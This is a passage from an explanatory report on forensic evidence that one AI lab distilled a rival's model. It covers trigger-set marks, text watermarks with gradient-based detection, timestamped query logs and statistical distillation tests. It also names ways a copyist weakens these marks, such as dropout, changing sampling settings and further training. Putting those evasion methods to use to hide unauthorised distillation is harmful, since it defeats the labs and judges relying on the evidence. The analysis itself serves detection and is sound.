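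A copyist can weaken the mark with dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training. In one test on a small CIFAR-10 network, dropout cut the share of wrong answers that the copy repeated to 25%, while accuracy fell from 79% to 77%. The designers reply that the judge can lower the passing threshold, but the judge would have to do this before seeing the result. If the copyist had unlimited genuine data, fine-tuning the copy or training a second copy from it could also remove the mark without losing accuracy. Liu and colleagues' false claims, which used altered pictures, also worked against DAWN.

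DAWN assumed at most a few tens of cooperating accounts, but distillers now spread their requests across many more. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, so even at the highest rate in the table, the average account would have received fewer than three wrong answers. The laboratory would have to work out which accounts belonged together and combine their trigger sets.

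Deliberately giving wrong answers is also a poor defence for language models. Customers who ask about medicine or tax law would object, and a distiller can often check an answer. The agencies describe software that evaluates answer quality to detect such defences.

### Watermarked text

A language model can carry a gentler mark, because there are often several good ways to continue a sentence. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" would both work. A model normally uses a random number to choose between such words. Anthropic's watermark, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the words in a long passage fit the choices it would produce.

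The watermark contains nothing about the customer, so unlike DAWN's trigger sets, it can't show which account collected the answers. It is also weaker in code and factual text, where the model has fewer free choices. That is a drawback here because the agencies say programming is one of the skills the Chinese companies wanted most.

The watermark also comes too late for most of the current dispute. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic still described it as a feature of future models, so any answers that Moonshot collected from Fable in July probably don't have it. Anthropic has since added it to older models, including Fable 5, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. For several of these, such as Claude Opus 4.5, the mark is unreliable if the customer changes the settings that control randomness, which a distiller could easily do.

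A student that learns from watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the choices that the key favours. The earlier way to detect this was to count how often the suspect's text contained those choices. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues use a more sensitive test:

1. Ask the suspect's model about 1,900 questions on one subject, such as mathematics.
2. Have the teacher answer 512 other questions on the same subject with its real key, then again with each of 999 decoy keys.
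3. For each set of answers, use a small unmarked model to calculate a gradient, which is the direction its weights would have to move to make that text more likely.
4. Remove the directions that ordinary unmarked models have in common.
5. Measure how closely the suspect's gradient lines up with the gradient for each key.

As in Zhu and colleagues' test with shuffled copies, the p-value comes from a ranking. If the suspect model never learned from the teacher's marked text, the real key has a 0.1% chance of ranking first among the 1,000 keys.

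At that false-alarm rate, the test detected 79% of 1,200 students when the watermark depended on the shortest stretch of preceding text, and 45% when it depended on the longest. The earlier test detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. As a control, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues trained 50 students on unwatermarked answers from the same teacher, and the new test flagged none.

The results depend heavily on what the examiner asks and what the rival did after distilling. The figures below are for students that learned mathematics from the teacher, with the longest stretch of preceding text and a 1% false-alarm rate:

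| Situation | Students caught |
|---|---|
| Questions like those in the training data | 83% |
| School-level word problems | 10% |
| Programming questions | 4% |
| Ordinary chat | 1% |
| Further reinforcement learning, then mathematics questions | 93% to 100% |
| Further training on general reasoning text, then mathematics questions | 1% |

A 1% detection rate is no better than chance, so a negative result is weak evidence that a student was not trained on the committed model's outputs. But when an examiner had both the student's weights and the answers it had learned from, the older group's version of the test for open models still found the mark in the weights of 95% of the students given the further training on reasoning text.

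As with a trigger set, the laboratory must commit to the watermark key before the rival's model appears, and the judge should count how many keys the laboratory has registered. Otherwise the laboratory could try 1,000 keys on the rival's text and claim the one that ranked first.

### Dated query logs

The laboratory's most direct evidence is its own record of who asked what. It can hash each exchange, combine the day's hashes in a Merkle tree and have the root timestamped. A tree with 16 million entries needs 24 levels, so the laboratory can later use 768 bytes of hashes to prove that a particular exchange was in the log. It needs to disclose only the suspected accounts' exchanges, so other customers' conversations stay private.

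The dates prevent the laboratory from inventing exchanges after a dispute begins, but not from logging false ones beforehand. They also don't show who was behind an account. The error rate of this evidence would depend mostly on how often the laboratory links an account to the wrong company, which is hard to measure when proxy networks mix many customers' traffic. Even a perfect log would show only that the rival received the answers, not that it trained a model on them.

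Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, use the log to test the rival's model as well. They took 500 questions and the teacher's written reasoning on each. They trained 50 comparison models to imitate that reasoning and another 50, without access to the teacher, to give standard reference answers. For each question, they measured how well a model predicted the teacher's reasoning word by word, and calculated whether its score looked more like the first group's or the second's. They added up the scores for all the questions to get one number for the model.

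On a single question, a distilled model scored higher than an independent one only about 67% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Over all 500 questions, the two groups' scores did not overlap. At a significance level of 0.02, the test flagged every distilled model and no independent ones.

With 50 independent comparison models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, so the lowest level the test can reach is about 0.02. That is too high for a laboratory with many suspects. If it tested 20 innocent companies, the chance of at least one false accusation would be about 33%. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 independent comparison models, which is affordable for the three-billion-weight model that Chen and Du used but not for a model like K3.

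Chen and Du mainly tested one teacher-student pair, and they assume that the suspect trained on the logged questions and in the same way as the comparison models. Their choice of innocent models may matter even more, because a real rival might have learned to reason from a third company's model or an earlier model of its own. Its reasoning could then resemble the teacher's more closely than a set of reference answers would. A judge should want the 50 to include such models before relying on the result.

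Rewording the teacher's reasoning before training made the suspect models harder to recognise. The test still flagged them at the 0.05 level, but their scores fell between those of the two groups.

Chen and Du point out that tests from 2025 give a similarity score or a ranking of possible teachers, with no limit on false accusations. No level of similarity is obviously enough for a judge to conclude that one model learned from another. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) reports experiments in which distillation made students' answers harder to tell from the teacher's, but some difference remained.

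### Answers that anyone could have found

A rival can also train on the laboratory's answers by accident. Customers post them on websites, and a company that collects public text for training will collect some of them. The text may not look AI-written, since Anthropic notes that people use Claude to proofread and translate their own writing. A thousand translated news articles in a rival's training data might therefore all be watermarked.

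A small amount of a committed model's output in another model's training data probably won't lead to a false accusation of large-scale distillation. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues' test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training answers had the watermark, and it detected more than 90% of student models once the share reached 75%. But the training set was 1,900 answers used in a short final stage of training, so these percentages may not apply to a model trained on billions of pages, where even a tiny share would be many texts.

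A harder case is a public collection made up entirely of one model's answers. Developers share such collections for training, and a rival could download one and train on it without opening an account with the laboratory. A watermark test would then correctly indicate that the rival's model had learned from the laboratory's text. The test can't show how the rival got the text, so it can't show that the rival broke the terms of use.

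The logs could help distinguish the two explanations. The laboratory could choose several thousand exchanges from the suspected accounts and a similar number from other customers in the same weeks, leaving out anything that appears on the public web. If the rival's model predicts the first group better than the second, it probably learned from those accounts, since a model trained only on public text should predict both groups about equally well. The laboratory would first have to measure the error rate of this comparison on models whose training history it knows.

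If the rival committed to its training data before the dispute, it can also offer evidence by opening that commitment to an examiner. The examiner can look for the logged exchanges and see which website or supplier each one came from.

### The committed model as a fixed teacher

All of these tests compare the suspect model with a teacher model that the laboratory controls. As with fine-tuned copies, the commitment from 2 March stops the laboratory from adjusting its model afterwards to resemble the rival's. An examiner can check the teacher against C and then use it to produce whatever answers the test requires.

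The examiner can check the log by running its questions through the committed model. If the laboratory saved the random values used to generate each answer, the model should give the same answers, apart from small differences caused by rounding. An entry that somebody made up or produced with another model would usually fail this check.

For this to work, the laboratory has to keep every version of the model that it sold access to. Companies often replace their models every few months, and a test on the September version may miss what a student model learned from the March one. The laboratory should record in each log entry which version answered, and commit to that version's weights, standing instructions and settings.

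The watermark key indicates which model was trained on the other's outputs. If the laboratory had trained its model on the rival's outputs, the two models might still give similar answers, but there would be no reason to expect the rival's text to match a key that the laboratory had fixed in secret.

An early commitment can also clear an innocent rival of training on the outputs of the laboratory's model, if the commitment covers the finished model the rival now offers and was made before the laboratory's model first answered anyone outside the company.
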